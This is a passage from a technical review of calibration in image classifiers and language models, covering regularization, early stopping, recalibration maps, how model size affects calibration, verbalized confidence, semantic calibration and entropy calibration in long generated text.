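They also checked the result on 25,000 real photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes. They first fitted a multiclass logistic regression to the true labels, then drew new labels at random from its predicted probabilities and trained another logistic regression on those. The second model was more overconfident on test images than the first, even though its family contained the true probabilities by construction, so a limited family was not needed to produce the error.

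The logistic regression on the two overlapping classes has only two parameters, so it needs little data to get close to its population optimum. But its ECE there is 0.118, and more data will not reduce it. The error that Bai and colleagues describe, by contrast, shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### Regularization and early stopping

Weight decay keeps the logits from growing, which makes a model underconfident at the population optimum but can offset overconfidence on a small sample. Guo and colleagues varied the weight decay of a 110-layer ResNet and found that calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Bai and colleagues expect a similar benefit in logistic regression if the penalty shortens the weight vector without turning it too far from the true direction.

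The bound that Fujisawa and Futami proved for penalized training contains both sides of this trade-off. For squared loss and the Laplace kernel with a single input, their limit on the smooth calibration error for new data, which holds with high probability, is

√(λ + e) + 30/√(nλ) + a term that shrinks as 1/√n,

where λ is again the weight of the penalty and e the shortfall of the optimizer. The first term grows with λ, while the second falls because a stronger penalty leaves fewer functions to choose from. With perfect optimization the best λ is 30/√n. Even then, the first two terms add up to 0.1 only when n reaches 144 million, so the bound explains why a moderate penalty is best but is far too loose to certify a real model.

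Stopping training early works similarly. In the setting of Wu and colleagues, gradient descent stopped at the right time approaches the true probabilities as the sample grows, but it gives badly calibrated predictions if it runs forever. After t steps of size η, the weights resemble those obtained with a penalty weight of 1/(ηt). The two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, had already proved that early-stopped ReLU networks with one hidden layer can approximate the true probabilities as closely as desired, given enough units, data and training steps. Both results assume a well-chosen stopping time, and the one that Wu and colleagues use depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

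Nakkiran and colleagues attribute much of the difference in calibration between language models and image classifiers to when training stops. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Image classifier developers care more about accuracy, so they often keep training after the test loss starts rising, as in the training run that Guo and colleagues describe.

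But a network stopped at its lowest held-out loss can still be miscalibrated. That loss is the lowest only among the models the training run passed through, and rescaling the logits can produce a model outside that run, which may have a lower loss. Berta and colleagues found that temperature scaling still significantly lowered the test loss of image classifiers stopped at their lowest validation loss.

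Calibration error and the loss left after recalibration can also be lowest at different penalty weights. Berta and colleagues showed this for logistic regression with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 examples. Their calculations indicate that the data determine which of the two reaches its minimum first. If most inputs are about equally informative, which they compare to image recognition, calibration error does, and the model then becomes overconfident while still learning to separate the classes. If a few informative inputs are mixed with many poor ones, the loss left after recalibration usually reaches its minimum first.

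They therefore recommend choosing the stopping point by the validation loss after temperature scaling, and applying the temperature at the end. In the example with 1,000 inputs, this lowers the final log loss by 2%, and the predicted reduction for some other kinds of data is as much as 25%. A developer who follows this advice may choose an overconfident network because the temperature, a single number, will correct the overconfidence later.

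### Telling the causes apart

One way to distinguish a shortage of data from a limited model family is to compare calibration on training and test data. Another is to check which recalibration map lowers the loss on held-out data.

| Source of the error | Calibration on training data | Calibration on new data | Correction that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Good, late in training | Overconfident | Mostly a temperature above 1 |
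| Strong weight decay, or stopping much too soon | Underconfident | Often underconfident | Mostly a temperature below 1 |
| Limited model family | Poor | Poor in the same way | Only a bent map |

The last row relies on the best rescaling factor being 1 at the population optimum. This is why only a nonlinear map of the logits helps the logistic regression on the overlapping classes. In the example with 100 weights and 10,000 examples, however, dividing the logits by about 1.07 removes nearly all of the error at both 0.8 and 0.9. A single factor is also enough for the Gaussian classes that Berta and colleagues studied.

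The large networks of 2017 fit the first row. Bai and colleagues cite one, a wide 32-layer ResNet with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-100. This 15-point gap equals its ECE, so almost all of its calibration error was overconfidence. For the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.3%, whereas isotonic regression, which is more flexible, reduced it only to 5.0%. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate scaling factor for each class, and the fitted factors were almost all the same.

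For LeNet, temperature scaling hardly changed the log loss, and isotonic regression raised it from 1.664 to 1.817. These results are no evidence that the small network needed a nonlinear correction, but the test was weak. Isotonic regression fit a separate curve for each of 100 classes using 5,000 held-out images, about 50 per class, so sampling error could easily have hidden a real improvement.

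These causes can also occur together. A network may be overconfident because it had too little data and still need a nonlinear correction after temperature scaling. Logits that are far from Gaussian can also make a nonlinear correction necessary, even when the model family is not limited. Retraining the same network on more data helps separate these cases, because it should reduce error that comes from the sample but not error that comes from the model family.

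## Are smaller language models less calibrated?

The effect of size is easier to isolate in language models than in image classifiers, because language models usually have little error from finite training data and log loss directly trains every next-token prediction. Even very small language models are close to calibrated on ordinary text, but smaller models are often clearly worse calibrated than larger ones on exam questions.

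These findings concern single tokens, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Errors can build up over long generated passages, where miscalibration decreases very slowly as models get larger, according to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025).

### Multiple-choice questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested four base models (models trained only to predict text) with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four shared a training setup and were trained on 850 billion tokens each, so they differed mainly in size. The tests included MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench, a large and varied suite. Each answer option had a letter, and a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it ranked highest.

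The ECE fell as model size increased in almost all cases. Kadavath and colleagues note that the BIG-bench collaboration had already found the same trend across a wide range of models. The Kadavath series starts at 800 million parameters because smaller models performed poorly on many of the tests.

Calibration also depended on the prompt, even with the weights unchanged. It improved when the prompt contained five solved examples and was worse when the model had to write out the chosen answer instead of its letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed calibration even in the largest model, which chose it too rarely.

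Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, controlled the training data more tightly by comparing eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. On MMLU, with five solved examples in each prompt, every model did only slightly better than chance. The ECE nevertheless fell steadily as size increased, because the larger models gave their chosen letters lower probabilities, closer to the roughly 25% that a model should give each option when guessing among four.

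Zhu and colleagues found the same steady improvement in three other families (LLaMA-2, FLAN-T5 and OPT), but the original LLaMA models included exceptions.

The trend is much less clear in chat models, which developers have trained further to hold conversations. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on the same questions from five datasets, with the same two prompts and no solved examples. Most were overconfident. The correlation between accuracy and ECE across the models was −0.21, which is not statistically significant.

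With only 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36, so more accurate models could still be considerably better calibrated. The models also came from seven series with different training data and methods, and the comparison used accuracy rather than size.

Results from chat models are weak evidence about calibration at the log-loss optimum, because chat training replaces log loss on ordinary text with other objectives. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing its logits by 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on instructions generally worsened its calibration, and that more passes through the instruction data worsened it further.

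### Ordinary text

Zhu and colleagues also tested the Pythia models on next-token prediction, the task they were trained for. They drew 100,000 positions from held-out parts of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, and compared each model's confidence in its most likely next token with how often that token was correct. The ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models.

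In a third task, which fell between the other two, models predicted the first token of a named entity, such as a person or place, in Wikipedia text. Accuracy and calibration both improved more with model size on this task than on ordinary text.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* gives more precise figures for ordinary text. It covers ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 96 web texts collected in August 2026. Their ECEs were between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. With 92,160 predictions in 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 0.4 points by chance, so the best of these models are hard to distinguish from perfectly calibrated ones on this measure.

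In the same tests, calibration improved slightly with size in Qwen2.5, a series of models from Alibaba. The ECE fell by 0.69 points between the models with 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.91. It hardly changed between 14 billion and 72 billion. In the newer Qwen3 series, the difference between 0.6 billion and 14 billion was 0.25 points, and its interval included zero.

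### Fitting corrections to public models

ECE for the top token ignores errors in the probabilities of all other tokens. The recalibration tests in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* can detect those errors too. To estimate the post-processing gap, the researchers fitted four kinds of map to each of 45 public models and measured the gains on held-out text.

The simplest map is a single temperature. A second shifts and rescales the logit of the top token's probability, then adjusts the other probabilities in proportion. A third, more flexible map gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset. The fourth is a small neural network with 32 hidden units that takes the full list of probabilities as input. The table shows the percentage reduction in log loss for eight of the models. Delphi is a series of openly released models trained on web text, code and mathematics.

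| Model | One temperature | Top token only | Scale and offset per token | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-70M | −0.001 | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Delphi-447M | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
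| Delphi-9.7B | 0.000 | −0.003 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The two simple maps gain less than 0.05% in all 45 models, as the theory predicts for networks that can rescale their own logits. These gains are not largest in the smallest models. The largest top-token gain is in Pythia-12B, the biggest model in its family.

The flexible maps gain more in small models, at least in some families. In Pythia, where every model trained on 300 billion tokens, a scale and offset per token gains between 0.0021 and 0.0036 bits per byte of text in models with up to 160 million parameters, and between 0.0006 and 0.0009 bits in models with 410 million or more. The 95% intervals for the models on either side of this drop do not overlap, although they leave out the uncertainty from fitting the map. The gains also fall with size in Delphi, but its larger models trained on more text. In Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the gains are small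 at every size.

### What a small gain proves

Each gain is only a lower bound on the calibration error, because a map may not remove all of that error. For Pythia, the map with a scale and offset per token has about 100,000 parameters, which the researchers had to fit on about 134,000 tokens. An earlier, larger correction network increased the loss in four of seven Pythia models.

Błasiok and colleagues proved bounds that relate gains in log loss to calibration error for yes-or-no events, such as whether the top token is correct. Pythia-12B's gain was 0.00031 bits per byte, or about 0.0010 nats per token (nats are units of log loss with natural logarithms). If a gentle correction gains this much, the smooth calibration error is at least 0.00025. If no gentle correction could gain more, the error is at most 0.022. This conditional upper bound is consistent with the measured ECE of at most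 1.6 points.

The bounds are harder to apply to the other gains because they cover only corrections of limited total size, and a map that changes tens of thousands of logits at once may exceed that limit. For scale, Pythia-70M's gain of 0.012 nats per token equals the average log loss a forecaster would add by giving a fair coin a 0.576 probability of heads instead of 0.5. For Pythia-12B, the equivalent probability is 0.536.

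These figures may also overstate the error at the log-loss optimum, because the test texts differ from the training texts. How much this can matter is shown by DataDecide, which includes models of the same design and size trained on two different text collections, C4 and Dolma. The gain from a scale and offset per token was 2.6 times as large for the C4 model as for the Dolma model at 190 million parameters, and 5.7 times as large at 1.3 billion. The choice of training text made more difference to this gain than a sevenfold increase in model size.

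The tests used the final weights, so some of the extra gain in the smallest Pythia models could also come from the rise in loss that Godey and colleagues found late in these models' training.

### A cleaner test on small models

A separate experiment in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* avoids most of these problems. The researchers trained their own transformers, with about 0.8 to 170 million parameters, to predict text one byte at a time, and tested them on the same collection of educational web text used for training. A flexible map was much easier to fit well because a byte has only 256 possible values and about a million bytes were available for fitting each correction.

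The table shows how much a correction network lowered the log loss of the individual models, in thousandths of a bit per byte. The last column is for models of the same size trained on eight times as much text.

| Parameters (millions) | Least training text | Eight times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 8.68 | 7.17 |
| 2.65 | 4.34 | 4.38 |
| 6.29 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 21.2 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 50.3 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
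| 170 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Here the smallest models clearly have the most calibration error. More training text barely reduces it at the two smallest sizes, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause. Rescaling the averaged predictions of several such models with a single temperature improved the loss by less than 0.0005 bits per byte at every size. The theory predicts that a limited model family will have a substantial error that neither rescaling nor more data removes.

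The correction network has 131,584 parameters, about a sixth as many as the smallest model. Judging by how the loss falls with size in these experiments, making that model a sixth larger, with training text to match, would lower its loss by about 0.035 bits per byte, four times the gain from the correction. At this size, extra parameters lower the loss more when used to predict text than when used for recalibration, which helps explain why the best small model can remain slightly miscalibrated.

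The same 131,584 parameters are less than 0.1% of the 170-million-parameter model. By the same estimate, they would lower its loss by only about 0.00007 bits per byte. The correction lowered it by between 0.00005 and 0.00038 bits per byte, depending on the amount of training text, so some of the remaining error probably comes from imperfect training.

Even in the smallest model, the error is modest. The correction lowers the loss by less than half a percent. The error is equivalent to giving a fair coin a probability of about 0.555 of landing heads.

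### Why exam questions give a different answer

The Pythia models are close to calibrated on ordinary text, but the smaller ones are noticeably worse calibrated on MMLU. One explanation is that exam questions are a tiny part of the training text. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer letter a probability of 45% but is right only 25% of the time. Correcting this would reduce the loss by 0.086 nats per question. If such letters made up one in a million training tokens, the average loss would fall by less than 0.0000001 nats. That is thousands of times smaller than the smallest gain the recalibration tests could detect, so training would do very little to correct the error.

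According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a model is calibrated on a benchmark only if no correction lowers its loss on that benchmark's questions. A low loss on the training text as a whole does not guarantee this, but they consider it plausible when the benchmark resembles a reasonably large part of that text.

The results from Zhu and colleagues fit this explanation. Model size affected calibration least on ordinary text and more on the names of people and places, which are a smaller and harder part of that text. On MMLU, smaller models were worse calibrated even though accuracy was about the same at every size. A small model has less capacity for corrections that apply only to rare kinds of text, so its calibration errors there can be larger even if its average calibration error is no larger.

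Limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues also followed a single 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through training. On ordinary text, its ECE settled at a low level early, while its accuracy kept improving. On MMLU, its accuracy barely changed, but its calibration improved until the last checkpoint, where the ECE rose. The earlier checkpoints had the same capacity as the later ones, so part of their calibration error came from what the model had not yet learned. The improvement Kadavath and colleagues saw after adding solved examples to the prompt also required no extra capacity.

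If rarity were the only problem, training directly on questions should remove the difference between sizes. Kadavath and colleagues came close to testing this by adding an output to each model and training it with log loss to predict whether the model would answer a trivia question correctly. On new trivia questions, the largest models were very well calibrated, but the smallest still had a higher calibration error. On other tasks, such as completing passages, even the large models were often badly calibrated, usually underconfident. Training on the right kind of question therefore helped a lot but didn't remove the effect of size. The limited number of training questions may account for part of the remaining effect.

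Small models may also be miscalibrated because they do not follow the format of the test. Kadavath and colleagues showed that format affects calibration, and a model that does not recognize a multiple-choice question may favour one letter for reasons unrelated to the answer. But if a model put much of its probability on words other than the four letters, its confidence in the chosen letter would be too low, whereas the smaller Pythia models were more confident than the larger ones. Failure to follow the format could still produce overconfidence if researchers rescale the four letters' probabilities to add up to 1, since the ratios between very small probabilities can be extreme.

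Badly formatted answers cannot explain the chat models' overconfidence. Plaut and colleagues found that most of their models almost always used the required format, and only weaker ones such as Falcon 7B had trouble. They scored unreadable answers as wrong with zero confidence, which counts as perfect calibration and so lowers a weak model's measured calibration error. This might hide some of the stronger models' advantage, but the effect is probably small because unreadable answers were rare.

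### Confidence stated in words

Many users never see a model's probabilities and can only ask it how sure it is. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by asking each for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on each dataset.

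Calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards this almost constant confidence. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE plus accuracy equals average confidence. The table shows this sum for Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.834 |
| 1.5 | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.979 |
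| 7 | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.922 |
| 14 | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.941 |

Accuracy almost triples, while the sum rises only slightly. If anything, stated confidence is higher for the larger models, which by itself would worsen an overconfident model's calibration.

Trouble with the format does not explain the calibration error here either. On one of the question sets, Llama3.2-1B followed the required format in only 27.7% of its responses, whereas Gemma3-1B did so in more than 96%. Yet Gemma3-1B was the worse calibrated of the two on ARC-Challenge, with an ECE of 0.69 compared with 0.55 for Llama3.2-1B. Both models were extremely overconfident on that benchmark, where each was right about a quarter of the time.

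The smallest models also show a limit of temperature scaling. Dividing a logit by a positive number cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so no temperature can calibrate a model whose confidence is always above 50% but whose accuracy is below 50%. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-0.5B had an accuracy of 22.4%, and the best temperature left an ECE of 0.283, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.276. Platt scaling, which also shifts the logit, reduced the ECE to 0.060.

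Stated confidence can vary with model size within a family. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compares models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and reports that the two smaller models were severely overconfident when stating their confidence, while the largest was not. The best-calibrated size also depended on the task. The largest model had the lowest ECE, 0.005, on one task, but on another, which required judging whether one sentence follows from another, all three were underconfident and the smaller two had lower calibration errors.

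In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) found that size had no consistent effect on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is a different property from calibration. They asked five models, from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, to judge their own answers, and took the confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in that judgment. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On MMLU, this was 72% for the smallest model and 62% for GPT-4.1, using the best of nine methods for each.

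A model that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one scores perfectly on this measure but is still miscalibrated. The scores are also somewhat too high because the best method for each model was chosen on the same questions used to score it. Plaut and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter itself and found that more accurate models were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83.

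These results don't show whether a small model is calibrated at its log-loss optimum. The models that wrote a confidence in Shen's tests had been instruction-tuned, which changes the objective. Even a base model learns from log loss only how likely a number is to come next in the text. If people in the training text usually write "95%" after an answer, the model should also make "95%" the most likely continuation, even if its own answers are right only half the time. Its next-token probabilities could then be perfectly calibrated while the confidence it writes is far too high.

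## Calibration over whole answers and long texts

A language model with well-calibrated next-token probabilities can still be miscalibrated about its answers. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Its confidence in Canberra is the total probability of all the strings with that meaning, not the probability of any single token. An image classifier can lower its confidence by shrinking a logit it has already computed, but a language model has to start adjusting at its first token, when the answer itself may be several words away. It can do so only if it can already predict how likely it is to end up answering Canberra.

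### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues group a model's possible responses by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of the largest group, and they count the model as correct if that group matches the reference answer. The model is semantically calibrated if it is correct on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise for every other level.

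Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no correction of a certain kind lowers the log loss of its full responses. The correction multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by a factor s, which may depend on the semantic confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A similar equivalence holds for ordinary classifiers.

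Suppose that a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. Multiplying the probability of the largest group by 0.643 brings the confidence down to 60% and lowers the log loss by 0.023 nats per answer. But the model generates tokens, not whole strings, so it has to turn this factor into changes in next-token probabilities. The rule is to multiply the probability of each candidate token by

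1 + (s − 1) · g,

where g is the chance that the response will end up in the largest group if that token comes next. The model then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies the rule to the first token of an invented response about Australia.

| First token | Original probability | Chance of ending at Canberra (g) | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.257 |
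| The | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.381 |
| It | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.229 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0 | 0.133 |

The arithmetic is trivial once the values of g are available, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small, shallow circuit can do it. Computing g is the hard part. The model needs the overall semantic confidence to choose s, and a separate g for each candidate token at every step of the response. It can compute these without the correct answer, because it only has to predict its own behaviour.

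If a network can compute these quantities with capacity to spare, its model family also contains its semantically recalibrated versions. Otherwise, those versions may lie outside the family, and the log-loss optimum can be semantically miscalibrated even if every next-token probability is nearly right on average.

### From the theorem to a prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They fully prove only part of their argument.

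Semantic calibration is provably equivalent to the absence of a useful correction. The argument then assumes that pretraining leaves no easily learned correction unused. The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues on large networks supports this assumption only partly, since it does not show what gradient descent finds. The remaining step has the same weakness, because the circuit shows that a model with access to g can represent the correction, but not that it would learn to.

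The prediction also simplifies the theory. It covers only the moment before the first token, which is probably the hardest point at which to predict the answer. It also requires the whole distribution of answers, although the correction needs only the probability of the largest group.

A low loss on the training text does not guarantee calibration on a particular set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated on several kinds of question at once if it can tell which kind it is answering, which is easy when the datasets are as distinct as theirs. They expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions about misconceptions are unlike most of the training text.

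### Tests on base models

To test the prediction, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). The researchers put five solved examples in each prompt and asked for a single word or phrase, a complete sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

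They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1. On the mathematics datasets, a program could usually extract and compare the final answers. Elsewhere, a 14-billion-parameter language model grouped the responses by meaning. The semantic confidence was the share of responses in the largest group.

Nearly all the base models, including models with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale, did not correlate with calibration error across the base models. On multiple-choice questions, however, smaller base models were often clearly worse calibrated.

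Nakkiran and colleagues do not explain why results differ between the two kinds of test. One possibility is that open questions give a weak model more ways to be wrong. If it has not learned the answer, its samples may scatter over many names or numbers, which makes its confidence low. On a multiple-choice question, a bias toward one letter can be enough to produce high confidence.

The measurements are too coarse to rule out that a small model is slightly worse calibrated than a large one. With 50 samples, the estimated probability of an answer whose true probability is 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.065. The researchers also smoothed their calibration measure over a width of 0.05, so a score of 0.02 guarantees only that changing the confidences by at most 0.07 on average would make them calibrated.

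### Chat models and step-by-step reasoning

Many of the models with further training were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned with log loss on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. DPO raises the probability of responses that people or other models prefer over alternatives, and it does not use a proper loss. Capacity cannot explain the difference, because all three versions have the same architecture and size.

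Among the overconfident configurations, more accurate models had lower calibration errors, mostly because a model's overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate. Nakkiran and colleagues saw little improvement beyond what this limit explains.

Base models that reasoned step by step were instead underconfident on mathematics, although the same models were calibrated when they had to answer the same problems immediately. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead. If 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers, the semantic confidence is 60%. A model with this pattern on every problem is right nearly 100% of the time under the plurality rule.

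The theory explains this failure. Step-by-step reasoning is useful because it lets a model reach answers that it could not compute immediately. Because the model cannot compute such an answer immediately, it also cannot predict the answer before it starts reasoning, so it cannot raise the probability of the lines of reasoning that lead to that answer.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reported more favourable results for long reasoning. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets of mostly scientific questions. Average response length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens across the datasets. All models in this part of the study were instruction-tuned or trained in reasoning. Of four confidence measures, only agreement between sampled final answers was well calibrated. Confidence stated in words and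 two methods based on token probabilities failed systematically.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Müller and colleagues compared the four methods across all models and datasets using the correlation between confidence and accuracy over bins of predictions. This correlation would be perfect for a model whose accuracy rose linearly from 50% at zero confidence to 100% at full confidence, even though the model would be underconfident everywhere below full confidence. On multiple-choice datasets, they also had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, which is a different task from producing an open answer. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues is compatible with calibration in models trained in other ways, though it gives no reason to expect it.

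Developers can also train directly for calibration over whole answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and adds a second reward for making agreement between samples track correctness. Any resulting calibration would come from that reward, not from log loss.

### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

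Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly, using Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model, and trained these weights to output the model's final answer immediately. If a model normally reasons step by step, its adapted version had to predict the answer that the reasoning would have reached, without writing the reasoning out.

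The researchers trained the model on its own answers to GSM8K problems, 50 per problem, whether right or wrong. On 2,000 held-out problems, they measured how far the adapted model's distribution of answers was from the original's. This distance is the adapted model's log loss minus the entropy of the original model's answers, and it is zero when the two distributions match.

Testing five models with three response styles gave 15 pairs of measurements. When the adapted model predicted the original model's answers well, the original was also well calibrated. Prediction and calibration errors were both large for step-by-step responses and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in complete sentences.

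That last case is the only sign in this experiment that a small model lacks an ability that larger models have. In a sentence like "Natalia sold 72 clips", the number comes after other words, so the model has to work it out, or at least estimate how likely it is, before choosing how to begin. The same model was not an outlier when it answered with only the number. Half a billion parameters may have been too few to predict the answer before phrasing it, but this is only one data point from one dataset.

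The rest of the pattern mostly separates step-by-step reasoning from direct answers. They differ in many ways besides how predictable the answer is, so 15 points cannot show that predictability causes the calibration. But the probe doesn't require correct answers, so a developer could use it to guess where a base model will be miscalibrated before collecting them.

### One coarse rescaling

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to a single, much coarser correction. They divide all possible texts by whether the model gives them a probability above some threshold. Let a be the share of real texts above the threshold and b the share of the model's own generated texts above it. They measure miscalibration as the absolute difference between a and b.

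Now multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by s and rescale. Apart from a constant, the expected log loss becomes

−a · ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) · b).

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is b − a. If the two shares differ, some other value of s gives a lower loss. A model at the optimum of any family that can express this rescaling must therefore have a = b. Kalai and colleagues say more cautiously that local optimization should make the difference small for any family powerful enough to approximate the rescaling.

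This is a weak form of calibration. A model that gives every possible text the same probability satisfies it. The condition applies at only one threshold, whereas the expected calibration error covers all levels of confidence. It is easy to measure by comparing how many training texts and generated texts exceed the threshold.

But even this rescaling may be difficult to do token by token. The rule with g applies here too, with g now the chance that the finished text will be above the threshold. Computing g is easy for a one-word answer, but for a page of text it depends on hundreds of tokens that the model has not yet generated.

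The training signal for this correction is also weak in long texts. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.7, the best rescaling lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per text, as in the Canberra example. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.000023 nats per token. A large model could have a miscalibration of 0.1 on this measure with almost no increase in its loss per token.

Kalai and colleagues use the measure to explain why base models produce false statements. They prove a lower limit on a model's error rate that falls as its miscalibration grows, so a model that never errs on unpredictable facts must be badly miscalibrated. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

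A limited model family can cause additional errors without causing miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model's input is only "out of", so it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, its error rate is at least one half. At its log-loss optimum, the model gives each ending a probability of one half, which is perfectly calibrated.

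### Entropy in long generated texts

Entropy calibration, which concerns whole passages, has improved much less with scale. Cao, Valiant and Liang study it in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* by comparing the entropy of a model's generated text with the model's log loss on human text. The entropy is the model's average log loss on its own text. If the two are equal, the model is as uncertain about its own text as it should be about real text. Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, and text with too little tends to be repetitive.

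If a model can rescale its logits, its entropy equals its log loss at the log-loss optimum, but only for next-token predictions that follow human-written text. During generation, the model's predictions follow its own text, which was not in its training data.

The difference can grow as the text gets longer. After an unusual token, the context is unlike those in the training data, so the next prediction is worse and the errors accumulate. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) restates a 2020 bound by Braverman and colleagues on how large the difference can become. For a model whose log loss is within 0.001 nats per token of the best possible, the bound stops being informative after about 500 tokens.

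Cao and colleagues measured the mismatch in four families of base models, from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, plus the prompt if there was one, and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. They used 5,000 examples of each kind. The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly along the passage, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising. The entropy rose at similar rates in small and large models on the Wikipedia passages and stories.

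They use a simplified model of learning to explain why size helps so little. The training data consist of m tokens whose frequencies follow a power law, with the frequency of the i-th most common token proportional to 1/i^α. Generated text is fine until it includes a token that appeared only once in training, after which it derails and its entropy jumps. If one token in 10,000 derails the text and derailment adds 3 nats of entropy per token, the average entropy at the 1,000th token is about 0.3 nats too high.

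The chance of producing such a token shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). For α = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so eight times as much data halves the chance. For α close to 1, as in ordinary language, the exponent is close to 0, so the chance barely falls, because more data keeps bringing in new rare tokens. The table compares these predictions with the fitted exponents for how calibration error changes with model size. The older families are Llama 2 and Pythia, and the newer ones are Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

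| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Older families | Newer families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
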